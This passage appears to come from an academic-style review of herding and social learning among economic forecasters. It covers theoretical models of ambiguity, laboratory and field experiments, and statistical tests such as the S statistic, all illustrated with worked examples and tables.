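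Chen (2026), in *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity*, studies people in this position. They choose in turn between two actions, and each wants their choice to match an unknown state. They know the quality of their own signals but not of other people's, so they consider a set of models of how informative those other signals might be. They update their beliefs separately under each model, then choose the action whose lowest expected payoff across the models is highest. Economists call this rule max-min expected utility.

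Ambiguity leads people to follow others for a reason that is not in the standard theory. Suppose a forecaster's signal is right 70% of the time and points to no recession. One person before her has predicted a recession, and she thinks his signal could be right anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time. If she averaged the two extremes, she would treat his signal as equal to hers and be indifferent between agreeing and dissenting. Instead she looks at the worst case for each choice. If she agrees, the worst case is that his signal is right only half the time, which leaves her with a 30% chance of being right. If she dissents, the worst case is that his signal is right 90% of the time, which leaves her with only a 21% chance, so she agrees.

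Chen's early poster on the model explains why longer runs are harder to break. The worst case for following the crowd is always that the others knew nothing, so its cost doesn't increase with their number. The worst case for breaking away is that every one of them was well informed, and that gets worse with each person added. If two earlier forecasters had each acted on such a signal, the worst-case chance of being right after dissenting would drop to 3%, and with three it would be 0.3%. The worst case for agreeing would still be 30%. (In the full model, people allow for the possibility that some predecessors were themselves only following.)

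The results depend on how strong private evidence can be. Signals are bounded if no one's evidence can exceed some fixed strength, and unbounded if people occasionally get arbitrarily strong evidence. In the standard theory, bounded signals can stop learning, though they don't always produce a strict cascade. With unbounded signals, someone eventually gets evidence strong enough to break any mistaken run, and the group settles on the right answer. Chen shows that even a tiny amount of ambiguity can trigger cascades when signals are bounded and can let a wrong herd persist when they are unbounded. With enough ambiguity, a cascade is almost certain whatever the true signals are like, because however strong a person's own evidence is, she can imagine predecessors so well informed that dissenting from them would be worse than following them.

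The result depends on people suspecting that others know a great deal. Chen's online appendix (2025) shows that, for a class of unbounded signals, a wrong herd can form and last if at least one of the models people consider overstates how informative their predecessors were, but if all the models understate it by enough, people keep breaking away and never settle on a choice. In a model without ambiguity, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023) similarly find in *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* that groups do badly when people overestimate the quality of their peers' information and can do better when they underestimate it slightly.

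A new regime could raise or lower forecasters' trust in one another. One forecaster might think that a colleague with a background in epidemiology has seen what is coming, while another might decide that nobody's track record matters any more. Chen's argument applies only to the first forecaster. People also may not guard against the worst case. Huang (2024), in *Learning about informativeness*, cites an experiment in which people underreacted to reports from sources of uncertain accuracy, which would make them slower to follow others.

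### Whether Chen's result applies to published forecasts

Chen's main result, which is for choices between two actions, changes when people have intermediate options. In the online appendix, people choose a number *x* from several between 0 and 1 and receive *x* if an event happens and 1 − *x* if it doesn't. If they think any degree of informativeness is possible, they all eventually make the safest choice, the one nearest one half. With options of 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%, that choice is 50%. They converge because 50% can never be badly wrong, and their predecessors' opinions no longer matter.

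Forecasts could also spread out while containing no information. The appendix shows that if people can hedge by choosing at random between two actions, they end up tossing a coin regardless of their own signals. Their choices then stay split about evenly forever, which an outsider could easily mistake for disagreement among people thinking independently. People who enjoy ambiguity and focus on the best case choose extreme actions instead. The same lack of knowledge about others can therefore lead to conformity, hedging or extreme actions, depending on the options available and people's attitude to ambiguity.

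Suppose a forecaster knows that either her signal or the consensus has lost three quarters of its precision, but not which. Under the weighting rule, her best estimate of growth would be 2.4% in one case and 3.6% in the other. If she guards against the worst case by minimising her largest expected squared error, she should publish the midpoint, 3%, as she would have in a calm year. Ambiguity moves her towards the consensus only if the possibilities she can't rule out favour the consensus more than her signal.

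Ambiguity can still make people inaccurate when they give numerical estimates. In *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025) study one person who estimates a number from sources of unknown precision and guards against the worst case. Even with unlimited data, she still has a range of possible answers, and her estimate is almost always wrong. A small amount of ambiguity can cause a large error. The paper is about learning from sources in general, so it doesn't show that forecasters copy one another. But it suggests that a panel could remain inaccurate for a long time after precedents stop applying, even if its members publish exact numbers and don't want to conform.

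Real panels also differ from Chen's sequence in ways that should weaken cascades. Members of the Philadelphia survey forecast at about the same time, after seeing the previous round's results. They also return every quarter, so in time they see the outcomes and can learn whose information was good. Someone with decades of her colleagues' forecasts to study has no reason to consider every possible degree of informativeness. That record is least useful just after a break, so Chen's mechanism is most plausible in the first weeks of a crisis and for yes-or-no calls made publicly one after another. For routine numerical forecasts, the theory gives a better reason to expect cautious forecasts near the middle of the possible range than copying.

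### When several things are unknown at once

The other objection that Chari and Kehoe discuss is that market prices can stop herding. If investors can see prices, a run of purchases raises the price until the next investor again has a reason to use her own information. Avery and Zemsky, in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (1998), found that this holds when the asset's value is the only unknown. Herds can form when traders are also unsure whether any important news has arrived. If, in addition, nobody knows how many traders are well informed, the price can move far from the asset's value. A run of purchases could then come from many people with good information or from a few with bad information and a crowd of followers, and traders can't tell which from the price.

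In Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2023), *Herding Through Booms and Busts*, entrepreneurs decide whether to adopt a new technology of unknown quality. Each has private information, but their signals share some noise because they read the same news and market reports. They can also see roughly how many others are adopting. High adoption may mean that the technology is good or that the early reports were too favourable.

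A hypothetical example shows why entrepreneurs can reasonably believe the wrong explanation. Suppose 30% of new technologies are good, and one in ten of the rest gets undeservedly glowing early reports. If adoption is high for both of these groups and low for all other technologies, an entrepreneur who sees high adoption should put the chance that the technology is good at 81%. If she concludes that it is good, she will be wrong about one time in five, and everyone else will make the same mistake at the same time.

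High adoption makes people more optimistic, so more of them adopt. At the height of the boom, nearly everyone invests regardless of their private information, so the adoption figures reveal very little. But adoption keeps falling short of what an excellent technology should produce, and the most pessimistic entrepreneurs eventually stop investing. Their decisions reveal information, and optimism collapses without any new outside shock.

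Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel calibrated the model to the dot-com boom of the 1990s, partly with the spread of forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found that it could broadly reproduce the rise and fall. This gives the model modest support, since they chose several of its parameters to match the same period. The model is about investment, but its mechanism would affect forecasts of a technology in the same way if forecasters had all read the same early results and treated each other's enthusiasm as independent evidence.

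Huang asks whether people can discover that nobody has any useful information. As in the standard models, people take turns choosing between two actions, but everyone's signals may be pure noise. If the two states are equally likely at the start, people lose nothing by acting as if their signals were informative, so they do. An observer who sees only their actions may never learn that the signals are noise.

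Whether an observer can learn that a group has no real information depends on how often the noise produces extreme signals. Suppose informative signals have a variance of 1 and a mean of +1 in the good state or −1 in the bad one, while the noise has a mean of 0. If the noise has a variance below 1, extreme signals are too rare to keep breaking a run of identical actions, so the group settles on an action that may well be wrong, and it looks to the observer like an informed consensus. If the variance is above 1, people keep switching actions forever, and the observer eventually learns that they know nothing. Agreement in an unprecedented regime therefore doesn't prove that anyone understands it.

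### One shared baseline or several models

Huang's model behaves differently when the two states are not equally likely, because one action is then the obvious default. Once people are sufficiently convinced that the signals are noise, they all take the default action and ignore what they see. They agree because they started with the same beliefs, without needing to imitate each other.

Economic forecasters have many defaults, such as average growth over the past twenty years, the central bank's inflation target or the latest official projection. Suppose they share a baseline of 2% with a precision of 1, and a new regime cuts the precision of their private signals to 0.1. A forecaster whose signal is 6% would publish 2.36%, and one whose signal is −2% would publish 1.64%. The eight-point gap between their signals shrinks to less than three quarters of a point in their forecasts.

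The baseline comes from the old regime, so it is very misleading unless the economy will return to something like its twenty-year average growth. Averaging the forecasts can't remove the resulting error because everyone uses the same baseline. A forecaster who understood this should give the baseline less weight, but after a real break she may have nothing to replace it with.

If forecasters replace the old model with different new ones, they will disagree. Suppose that after a sudden fall in output, half of a panel predicts growth of 4% using a model in which the economy rebounds, and the other half predicts −2% using a model in which bad debts depress spending for years. The consensus is 1%, which nobody expects. More data may not narrow the gap much, since the first group can read another weak quarter as a delay in the rebound, while the second can read it as proof of lasting damage. Huang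 cites a 2016 result by Acemoglu and colleagues that even slight uncertainty about how to interpret evidence can leave people with different starting beliefs far apart in the long run.

Forecasters are more likely to use the same baseline when a prominent number is available and nobody has a convincing alternative. They are more likely to split when several past episodes each seem to be a partial match. In a pandemic recession, for example, some may draw on natural disasters and others on banking crises. Both outcomes can occur even if every forecaster publishes her best estimate. The table lists each mechanism's predictions for when past episodes are a poor guide, and includes reputational shading for comparison.

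| Mechanism | Herding | Disagreement | Accuracy of the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest weighting, and private signals lose more precision | None, but forecasts move towards the old consensus | Falls | Improves slowly, since little new information enters |
| Honest weighting, and the old consensus loses more precision | None | Rises | Improves faster, as private signals replace stale information |
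| Cascade in yes-or-no calls | None, but later forecasters ignore their own signals | Falls | Little better than one person's forecast |
| Worst-case reasoning with two options | None, but people follow even weak evidence | Falls | May stay wrong however many people join |
| Worst-case reasoning with a safe middle option | None | Falls | Poor, because forecasts no longer depend on the evidence |
| Early information with unknown shared noise | None | Falls in a boom and rises as beliefs turn | Can be badly wrong until a sudden correction |
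| Shared baseline | None | Falls | Good only if the baseline still holds |
| Different models | None | Rises | Good only if the models' errors offset one another |
| Reputational shading, and private signals lose more precision | Rises | Falls | Worse than that of honest forecasts |

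## Laboratory and field experiments on following the crowd

In an experiment, the researcher supplies the participants' information. If a participant sees a signal that she knows to be right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) gives her best estimate, and the researcher can measure how far her answer departs from it. Readers of a published growth forecast can't tell whether the forecaster herded, because they don't know how good her own information was.

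The first experiments of this kind, several of which Sanchez (2017) reviews in *Ambiguity in Social Learning*, tested information cascades. In a 1997 experiment by Anderson and Holt, participants guessed in turn which of two urns their balls were drawn from, after seeing their own ball and hearing the earlier guesses. Most followed the others when Bayes' rule favoured going against their own ball, but in 26% of these cases participants still guessed the urn their own ball suggested. Goeree and colleagues later ran sequences of 20 or 40 people and found that more than 85% of cascades broke, although a cascade among rational people would have lasted. Under ordinary laboratory conditions, people seem to follow others too little.

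These participants earned money only for being right, so they had no reason to report anything but their best estimate. Their errors show how people form those estimates when they can see what others think. Testing for herding in the narrow sense requires a reward for something besides accuracy.

### A test of the reputation model

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, offered such a reward to participants at Bocconi University in Milan. Each ball in their experiment had a coloured shell around a hidden core and came from one of two equally likely urns. Shell and core always matched in the "informative" urn, while in the other the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. One participant, the reporter, saw the shell and announced a colour. Another, the evaluator, then saw the announcement and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from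 the informative urn. Neither participant knew which urn was in use.

The core stands for the outcome being forecast, and the informative urn stands for an able forecaster. Reporters earned more when evaluators thought the urn was informative, and evaluators earned more for accurate estimates. Blue was always the expected outcome, because either six or eight of every ten balls had blue cores. A reporter who saw a blue shell had to announce blue, but one who saw an orange shell could announce either colour. Announcing blue after seeing orange corresponds to shading a forecast towards what everyone expects.

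The 94 participants played 64 rounds, and the number of blue cores changed every 16 rounds. The table shows the reporter's incentives if the evaluator trusts her completely, and how often experienced reporters chose to be truthful. "Reputation" is the average probability that a fully trusting evaluator would assign to the informative urn.

| | Six in ten cores blue | Eight in ten cores blue |
|---|---|---|
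| Chance that an orange shell has an orange core | 67% | 43% |
| Reputation from announcing orange | 44% | 29% |
| Reputation from announcing blue instead | 22% | 38% |
| Rounds in which reporters chose to be truthful | 49% | 37% |

A trusting evaluator puts the chance that the urn is informative at two thirds if the reporter's announcement matches the core and at zero if it doesn't, so the reporter wants to match the core. When eight in ten cores are blue, announcing blue is still more likely to match, even after she has seen an orange shell.

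Her incentives also depend on whether the evaluator trusts her. If he expects every reporter to announce blue, he learns nothing from a blue announcement and leaves his estimate at 50% whatever the core turns out to be. She then does better by announcing blue than by telling the truth, even when only six in ten cores are blue. With that prior, she does better by being honest only if he believes reporters are truthful more than 57% of the time.

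Reporters were significantly more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts. This counts against the idea that people with reputations to protect shade their forecasts more whenever the outcome is harder to foresee. When the public expectation is weak, matching it does less to protect their reputations.

In an earlier abstract of the paper, Meloso and colleagues highlighted two results that standard theory did not predict. The first was how often reporters were honest. When eight in ten cores were blue, telling the truth after an orange shell lowered a reporter's reputation by about ten percentage points, and the theory predicts that nobody will do it. Yet reporters chose to be truthful in more than a third of rounds. About 30% were truthful most of the time under both priors, perhaps because they disliked lying. Another 41% usually misreported under both, and only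 15% switched between honesty and misreporting as the theory predicts.

The other surprise was that evaluators lowered their estimates too far after a blue announcement proved wrong. Reporters misreported more when eight in ten cores were blue, so a wrong blue announcement should have been weaker evidence about the urn. Given how reporters actually behaved, evaluators should have put the chance of an informative urn at 44%, but their average estimate was 30%. With six in ten blue cores, the correct figure was 40% and their average estimate was 35%. They seem to have treated accuracy as a sign of honesty. This mistake made misreporting less profitable, though not by enough to stop it.

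To separate the reporters' behaviour from the evaluators', Meloso and colleagues repeated the game with computers as evaluators. When the computer always treated reports as truthful, truthfulness rose by 17 percentage points, to about 66%, when six in ten cores were blue, and didn't change when eight in ten were. When the computer started with no assumption about reporters' honesty and learned from experience, reporters behaved as they had with human evaluators. An uncertain outcome therefore makes honesty worthwhile only if clients already expect forecasters to be honest, and clients who have just watched their forecasters miss a crisis may not.

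The paper concludes that firms should trust experts more when the outcome being forecast is more uncertain. The experiment supports this only if the experts' private information stays equally good, because it varied the prior but kept the chance that a reporter's signal was informative at one half. An unprecedented regime usually makes private signals less informative too, and the reputation models then allow shading to increase.

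Reporters also could not exaggerate, because they could misreport only towards the expected colour. The experiment therefore could not detect anti-herding, and a reporter who chose at random would have looked like someone who herded half the time.

### Doubting the other person's reasoning

Participants in that game knew the odds, whereas the theories of ambiguity concern people who don't know how far to trust one another. *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2018) comes closer to that situation. Students at University College London estimated the probability that a good was worth 100 rather than 0, when both values were equally likely at the outset. One participant saw a signal that was right 70% of the time and gave an estimate. A second participant saw only that estimate and gave his own, then received a separate signal of the same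 quality and gave another estimate.

The researchers calculated from each answer how much weight a person had put on a piece of information. A weight of 1 matches Bayes' rule, and a weight of 2 means the person treated one signal as if it were two. People who had only their own signal gave it a median weight of exactly 1, though individuals varied widely.

Participants gave another person's answer slightly less weight, with a median of 0.94, and gave bolder answers more weight. An answer between 50% and 67% got a weight of 0.48, while one above 83% got 1.31. Boldness should not have mattered, because everyone's signal was equally good and only about 3.5% of the first participants moved in the wrong direction. After seeing any answer above 50%, the second participant should have said about 69%. If forecasters react in the same way, a confident outlier will attract more followers than her information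 justifies.

The most striking results came after the second participant saw his own signal. The table compares these results with those from a control group, in which one person, working alone, saw both signals.

| Median weight on the new signal | After another person's answer | After one's own earlier signal |
|---|---|---|
| The new signal agrees | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| The new signal disagrees | 1.70 | 1.00 |

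A participant who believes her predecessor and says 70% should return to 50% after a signal pointing the other way, because the two pieces of evidence cancel out. With a weight of 1.70 on that signal, she ends up at about 36%, not far above the 30% that her own signal alone would imply. More than 70% of the answers after a contrary signal were below 50%.

The proposed explanation is that people hold several theories about whether their predecessor understood the task, and at each stage adopt the one that best fits what they have seen. They have no reason to doubt him when a signal agrees with him, but when one disagrees, they suspect he got it wrong and discard most of what they had learned from him.

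De Filippis and colleagues tested this with another 56 participants, who estimated the chance that their predecessor had seen a favourable signal. Under Bayes' rule, a participant's own signal should barely affect that estimate, but participants lowered it substantially when their own signal disagreed.

In this experiment, ambiguity about other people led participants to give those people less weight, but only when the participants' own evidence disagreed. This is close to the opposite of the worst-case reasoning in Chen's model, in which people follow a crowd because it might be very well informed. In the published version, de Filippis and colleagues report that their results conflict with Full Bayesian Updating, in which people keep every theory and revise each one separately. Chen's model assumes that people update this way.

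However, the researchers inferred the ambiguity from people's answers rather than varying it. Participants also knew that their own signal was right 70% of the time, whereas a forecaster who distrusts her colleagues in a new regime usually has reason to distrust her own model too.

### Experiments that vary ambiguity

In an undergraduate thesis at Columbia University, Sanchez asked participants to guess whether an urn was mainly red or mainly blue, and varied what they knew about their own signals. In some rounds they knew what share of the balls matched the urn's main colour, and in others they knew only that it was more than half. Sometimes they saw other people's draws, and sometimes only other people's guesses.

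Hiding the exact share should not affect a rational guess. Suppose a participant has seen three red balls and two blue ones, and each ball matches the urn's main colour with probability *a*. The likelihoods of this draw from a red urn and a blue urn are in the ratio *a*³(1 − *a*)² to *a*²(1 − *a*)³, or *a* to 1 − *a*, so red is the better guess for any *a* above one half. Ambiguity about whether other people guess sensibly could still matter, because it affects how much a participant can learn from their guesses.

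Sanchez found little or no effect of either kind. Participants followed Bayes' rule in more than 80% of rounds. About 35% of them disliked ambiguity in a separate test, but even they showed no sign of assuming the worst about other people's rationality.

This is weak evidence about forecasting. Participants chose between only two colours, so one who trusted others a little less would often have made the same guess. Hiding the share also made everyone's signals equally ambiguous, so participants had no reason to think their own information had lost more value than other people's.

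Bopp and le Roux (2023), in *Social learning under ambiguity*, report a similar result from a different task. People learned from their group's choices, but ambiguity made no significant difference to how much they learned. Under the preregistered plan, *Analyzing learning under ambiguity* (Bopp and le Roux, 2021), participants would choose between two lotteries, see what others in their group had chosen and then have a chance to revise their choice. The lottery tickets would be harder to read in the ambiguous condition. Bopp and le Roux planned to recruit 420 people, half for each condition.

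The plan describes a setting in which both private and social signals become less informative. If both lose value equally, people who weigh them sensibly should keep the same balance between them. The result is therefore consistent with sensible behavior, but it doesn't show what people would do if only one source had become unreliable.

Other experiments suggest that ambiguity makes people more responsive to new evidence. Sanchez describes one, published by Moreno and Rosokha in 2015, in which people watched balls drawn from two urns. They gave each new draw too much weight only when they didn't know the possible mix of balls precisely. Participants couldn't see what others thought, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about herding.

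People can also pick up one another's attitudes to uncertainty. *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* describes two experiments, with 40 and 56 people, in which participants watched someone else's choices and became more like that person in their willingness to accept both known and unknown odds. With known odds, they moved further towards cautious people than towards adventurous ones. The researchers found no reliable difference of this kind with unknown odds. These are changes in taste rather than belief, but they could affect how extreme a forecast panel members dare to publish.

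None of these studies found that ambiguity made people put more weight on others' views. But they didn't test Chen's model directly, which would require making the quality of other people's information ambiguous while holding everything else constant.

### Advice on hard tasks

Research on advice comes closer to supporting the idea that people follow others more when they feel unsure. Most of it finds that people rely too little on advice, but in *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2007), Gino and Moore found that this depends on how hard the task is. They asked people to estimate the weight of someone in a photograph, then gave them another person's estimate and let them revise their own. People relied too little on the advice when the photograph was clear and too much when it was blurred, whether they received the advice automatically or had to ask for it.

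(Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation found research misconduct in other papers, a finding she disputes. This paper was not among them.)

If a blurred photograph makes a participant's estimate and her adviser's estimate equally unreliable, she should give the advice the same weight as she would if the photograph were clear. People who give it more weight may notice how hard they find the task but forget that others find it just as hard. Forecasters who make the same mistake in a crisis would move towards the consensus more than they should, even with no reputation to protect. The consensus would then lose information, although this would not be herding in the narrow sense.

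A difficult task only partly reproduces a lack of precedent. Participants estimating the weights of people in blurred photographs still knew roughly what ordinary people weigh. In an unprecedented regime, the usual range of answers may be wrong.

Forecasting in a new regime may also feel easy at first. An economist who ran her usual model in August 2008 would have got a precise number and no sign that the task had become harder. The photograph experiment is therefore better evidence about forecasters who realize the task has become hard than about those who haven't yet noticed. The first group should be larger a few weeks into a crisis than on its first day.

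### What visible estimates do to the average

*Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang's study of the earnings-forecasting website Estimize, found that seeing other forecasts made individual users' forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate.

Suppose forty forecasters each have a private signal with a typical error of one point, and their errors are independent. They can also see a published number with a typical error of one point. The first two rows of the table compare forecasters who publish their own signals with forecasters who average them with the published number. The last two rows repeat the comparison after a new regime adds the same error, also typically one point, to every signal and the published number.

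| | Typical individual error | Typical error of the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Own signals only | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Own signals averaged with the published number | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Own signals only, with a shared error | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| Averaged with the published number, with a shared error | 1.22 | 1.12 |

In the calm case, each forecaster gains by using the published number, but its error then enters all forty forecasts and doesn't average out, so the consensus error more than triples. When the forecasters' information shares an error, the consensus error rises by only about a tenth, because the consensus was already poor. Hiding forecasters' predictions from one another therefore helps least when everyone's information is wrong in the same way, which is a real danger in a new regime.

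The original pattern on Estimize could have had another cause, since users chose whether to look at other forecasts. Da and Huang therefore worked with the company on a field experiment that hid the other forecasts from randomly selected users for randomly selected stocks. The consensus of these "blind" forecasts was more accurate, and in November 2015 Estimize started hiding the consensus from users until they had submitted their own forecast. The experiment is unusually good evidence because the forecasters were predicting real earnings on a working platform. But quarterly earnings have a long record, and the experiment did not compare familiar with unfamiliar conditions.

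The laboratory evidence on group accuracy is more divided. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, some saw their group's average, some saw everyone's answers and some saw neither. The answers of students who saw either moved closer together, and those students became more confident, but their groups did not become reliably more accurate. Anyone who took the narrower range of answers as a sign of knowledge would therefore have been misled.

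Becker, Brackbill and Centola replied in 2017 with *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, an online experiment with 1,360 people. When everyone could see the answers of the same number of others, the group's average became more accurate even as individual answers grew more alike. When everyone could see one particular person's answer, the average moved towards that answer, and became more accurate only if the correct answer lay in that direction.

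The improvement depended on who changed their minds. People whose first answers were more accurate tended to revise them less. Suppose the true answer is 100 and three people guess 90, 120 and 180, for an average of 130. If the first two move a tenth of the way to the average and the third moves halfway, the average falls to about 123. If instead the person who guessed 90 moves halfway and the other two move a tenth of the way, the average rises to about 135.

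In a new regime, the benefit of seeing other forecasts may therefore depend on whether the stubborn forecasters are also the accurate ones. In familiar conditions they plausibly are, since people who know a subject well have reason to stick to their views. After the regime changes, the most confident forecasters may be those with the longest experience of a model that has just failed. Becker and colleagues did not test that case. Their result for the highly visible person also suggests a risk in crises, when many forecasters may be watching one central bank or one famous modeller.

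### Applying the results to professionals in a new regime

The experiments vary several things that also change when precedents fail, but participants always kept a good deal of familiar ground.

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Meloso and colleagues | How predictable the outcome was, and who judged the reporters | The contents of both urns |
| De Filippis and colleagues | Whether earlier evidence came from another person | The accuracy of every signal |
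| Sanchez | Whether people knew the accuracy of signals, and whether they saw draws or guesses | The two possible urns and their even odds |
| Bopp and le Roux | How ambiguous the lotteries were | The choice between two lotteries |
| Gino and Moore | How hard the photographs were to judge | The usual range of human weights |
| Lorenz and colleagues, and Becker and colleagues | Which other answers people could see | A fixed answer that others already knew |
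| Da and Huang | Whether users could see other forecasts | A long record of company earnings |

None of these experiments varies whether the regime has a precedent. An experiment could do so by having people forecast a stable process for many rounds, then changing the process without telling them what the new one was. If participants could see one another's forecasts throughout, the researcher could measure whether they relied on others more after the change, and whether they started doing so before or after noticing it. Rewarding half the participants for appearing skilled would separate herding from honest uncertainty.

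In the reputation experiment, when eight in ten cores were blue, reporters learned to misreport as they gained experience. This hints weakly that people new to a situation may be more honest because they haven't yet worked out what their audience rewards. If so, reputational herding would be weaker at the start of a new regime and stronger once forecasters have seen which of their colleagues lost clients. But the participants were learning a new game, whereas professionals in a crisis already know what their audience rewards, even though the economy is unfamiliar.

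Professionals differ from these participants in other ways. A reporter in Milan earned about €36 for two and a half hours, was rematched with an evaluator every round and had no reputation to keep after the session. A bank's chief economist might lose standing built over years through one conspicuous error, so the experiments probably understate the motive to herd. But she also has weeks to think, has colleagues to challenge her and knows which of her rivals tend to be right, so she may make fewer of the errors that students make when judging someone else's answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a motive or mistake exists than of its size among professional forecasters.

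## How herding is tested in published forecasts, and why the tests mislead

Outside the laboratory, nobody can calculate a forecaster's best estimate. Chen and Jiang (2005) point out in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information* that researchers see the forecast and some measure of the consensus, but not the forecaster's private signal, its precision or the weight she gave it. Researchers therefore have to look for patterns that herding would produce in errors, revisions or the spread of forecasts, but other things can produce the same patterns.

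The most obvious sign of herding is closeness to the consensus, but that distance depends on a forecaster's skill as well as strategy. Suppose the consensus has a precision of 1. One analyst should give her own information a weight of 10%, but she exaggerates and gives it 15%. Another should give his 50%, but he herds and gives it 40%. By Chen and Jiang's formula, her forecasts will typically lie 0.47 points from the consensus and his 0.57, so a ranking by distance would wrongly identify her as the herder. In about 1.4 million forecasts of company earnings from 1985 to 2001, more skilled analysts were further from the consensus, yet they overweighted their own information less.

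### Overshooting on the side away from the consensus

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) proposed a test based on forecast errors instead. If a forecaster publishes her best estimate, the outcome should be equally likely to fall above or below it, wherever the consensus lies. If she herds, she moves her forecast from her best estimate toward the consensus, so the outcome will usually fall on the side of her forecast away from the consensus. If she anti-herds, she moves her forecast away from the consensus, and the outcome will usually fall on the side nearer to it. The S statistic measures these departures from equal odds.

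1. Take all the forecasts above the consensus and find the share that turned out too high.
2. Take all the forecasts below the consensus and find the share that turned out too low.
3. Average the two shares.

A value of 0.5 means neither herding nor anti-herding. Lower values point to herding and higher ones to anti-herding. *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) uses the consensus from the previous survey, which forecasters could have seen, and leaves out the forecaster's own number.

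Suppose the consensus forecast for growth is 1%, a forecaster's best estimate is 2%, and the errors in that estimate are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If she publishes 1.5%, her forecast has a 0.31 chance of being above actual growth. If she publishes 2.5%, the chance is 0.69. A forecaster whose best estimate is 0% has the same chances of being below actual growth if he publishes 0.5% or -0.5%, so S is 0.31 when both forecasters move toward the consensus and 0.69 when both move away from it.

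Averaging the two shares removes some biases. If everyone is too optimistic, more of the forecasts above the consensus turn out too high, but fewer of those below it turn out too low. Bernhardt and colleagues designed the test to withstand common optimism, shared information and industry-wide surprises. They applied it to forecasts of company earnings and found that analysts anti-herd, overshooting the consensus in the direction of their private information. Chen and Jiang also found that analysts gave their own information too much weight on average, mainly when it was more favourable than the consensus.

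Other indirect tests suggest that stock analysts do herd. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that share prices change more when an analyst's new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves toward it. They infer that investors know analysts herd and so take a move away from the consensus more seriously. But investors would react in the same way if the analysts who stood apart had better information. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses a prediction from game theory that, as the number of forecasters grows, their forecasts should bunch together if each gains by resembling the others and spread out if each gains by differing. It reports strong evidence of an incentive to herd in earnings forecasts, the kind of forecast in which Bernhardt and colleagues found anti-herding.

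### How a crisis moves S when behaviour stays the same

Outcomes are harder to predict in a crisis, and this alone moves S towards 0.5. The table repeats the example with errors four times as large.

| Published forecast | S with a standard deviation of 1 | S with a standard deviation of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (herding) | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 2.0% (best estimate) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5% (anti-herding) | 0.69 | 0.55 |

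The forecaster who publishes 2.5% exaggerates by half a point in both columns, but errors are now so large that the half point has little effect on S. She would have to exaggerate by two points to keep S at 0.69. A researcher who compared the two periods might conclude that she had become less willing to depart from the consensus.

A regression can avoid this particular problem. Let *w* be the weight that a forecaster's signal deserves and *k* the weight she gives it. Chen and Jiang show that her expected error (forecast minus outcome) is

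(1 − *w* / *k*) × (forecast − consensus).

The slope is negative for herding and positive for anti-herding. In the example, it is −1 for the forecaster who publishes 1.5% and 1/3 for the one who publishes 2.5%, whatever the size of the errors. But a few extreme months can dominate a regression, whereas S weights every forecast equally, so neither method is clearly better for a crisis.

S can also move because the outcome falls outside the whole range of forecasts. If growth is lower than anyone predicted, every forecast above the consensus is too high and none below it is too low. The two shares are then 1 and 0, so S is exactly 0.5, provided there is at least one forecast on each side. This happens even if the panel consists of extreme herders or extreme anti-herders. Rülke and colleagues consider it a strength of S that a common shock raises one share and lowers the other. This does prevent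 a false finding of herding or anti-herding, but a large enough shock also hides any that is present.

Such misses can happen without a crisis. In the last monthly survey for 1995, forecasts of that year's US growth ranged from 2.6% to 3.4%, according to data in *Copycats and Common Swings* (Gallo, Granger and Jeon, 2002). The first official figure was 2.1%.

A fall in S from, say, 0.6 to 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that herding has increased. A fall clearly below 0.5 is stronger evidence, because neither distortion can push S below 0.5, but it isn't conclusive when the sample contains only a few large surprises. Suppose 40 forecasters face a slump. Thirty-eight cut their forecasts below the old consensus and two stay above it, but growth turns out lower than anyone predicted. In the recovery, 38 move above the latest consensus and two stay below it, and growth turns out higher than anyone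 predicted.

Each episode alone gives an S of 0.5. Pooling them gives an S of 0.05, because only two of the 40 forecasts above the consensus were too high and only two of the 40 below it were too low. The usual formula treats the 80 forecasts as independent, which puts this result about eight standard errors below 0.5. But all 80 forecasts could be honest, and the sample contains only two surprises.

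### Revisions towards the consensus

Consensus Forecasts, a monthly poll, collects up to 24 successive forecasts of each calendar year's growth from each participant. Gallo and colleagues used its data for 1993 to 1996 to test whether forecasters moved towards the group. They related each new forecast to the forecaster's own previous one and to the group's average and spread in the previous month.

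The 17 American forecasters put a weight of 0.85 on their own last forecast and 0.04 on the group's average. Gallo and colleagues call the imitation in the US quite strong, and the effect is statistically clear. But with a weight of 0.04, if the group's average were one point higher, the next forecast would rise by only 0.04 points. British forecasters varied more. The average had a significant positive effect on 19 of the 31, and its estimated weight reached 0.61 for one of them. In Japan, two of the ten forecasters gave significant weight to the average but not to their own last forecast.

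Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate imitation from new information in a revised forecast. The result of a herding test depends heavily on which consensus it uses. Suppose everyone submits their January forecasts at the same time. One forecaster says 3%, then learns that the average was 2%. If she moves to 2.5% in February, she may only be learning from an average she couldn't see before. A test that compares her January forecast with the January average (the current consensus) would still count her revision as herding.

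The alternative is to measure the forecaster's distance from December's average (the lagged consensus). She already knew that average in January and, if honest, had given it the weight it deserved, so her distance from it should not predict her next revision. But this test can miss herding if she had learned her colleagues' new views from newspapers and client notes by January, because she may have herded towards those views instead of the old average. December's and January's averages are probably furthest apart in a crisis, when views change fastest.

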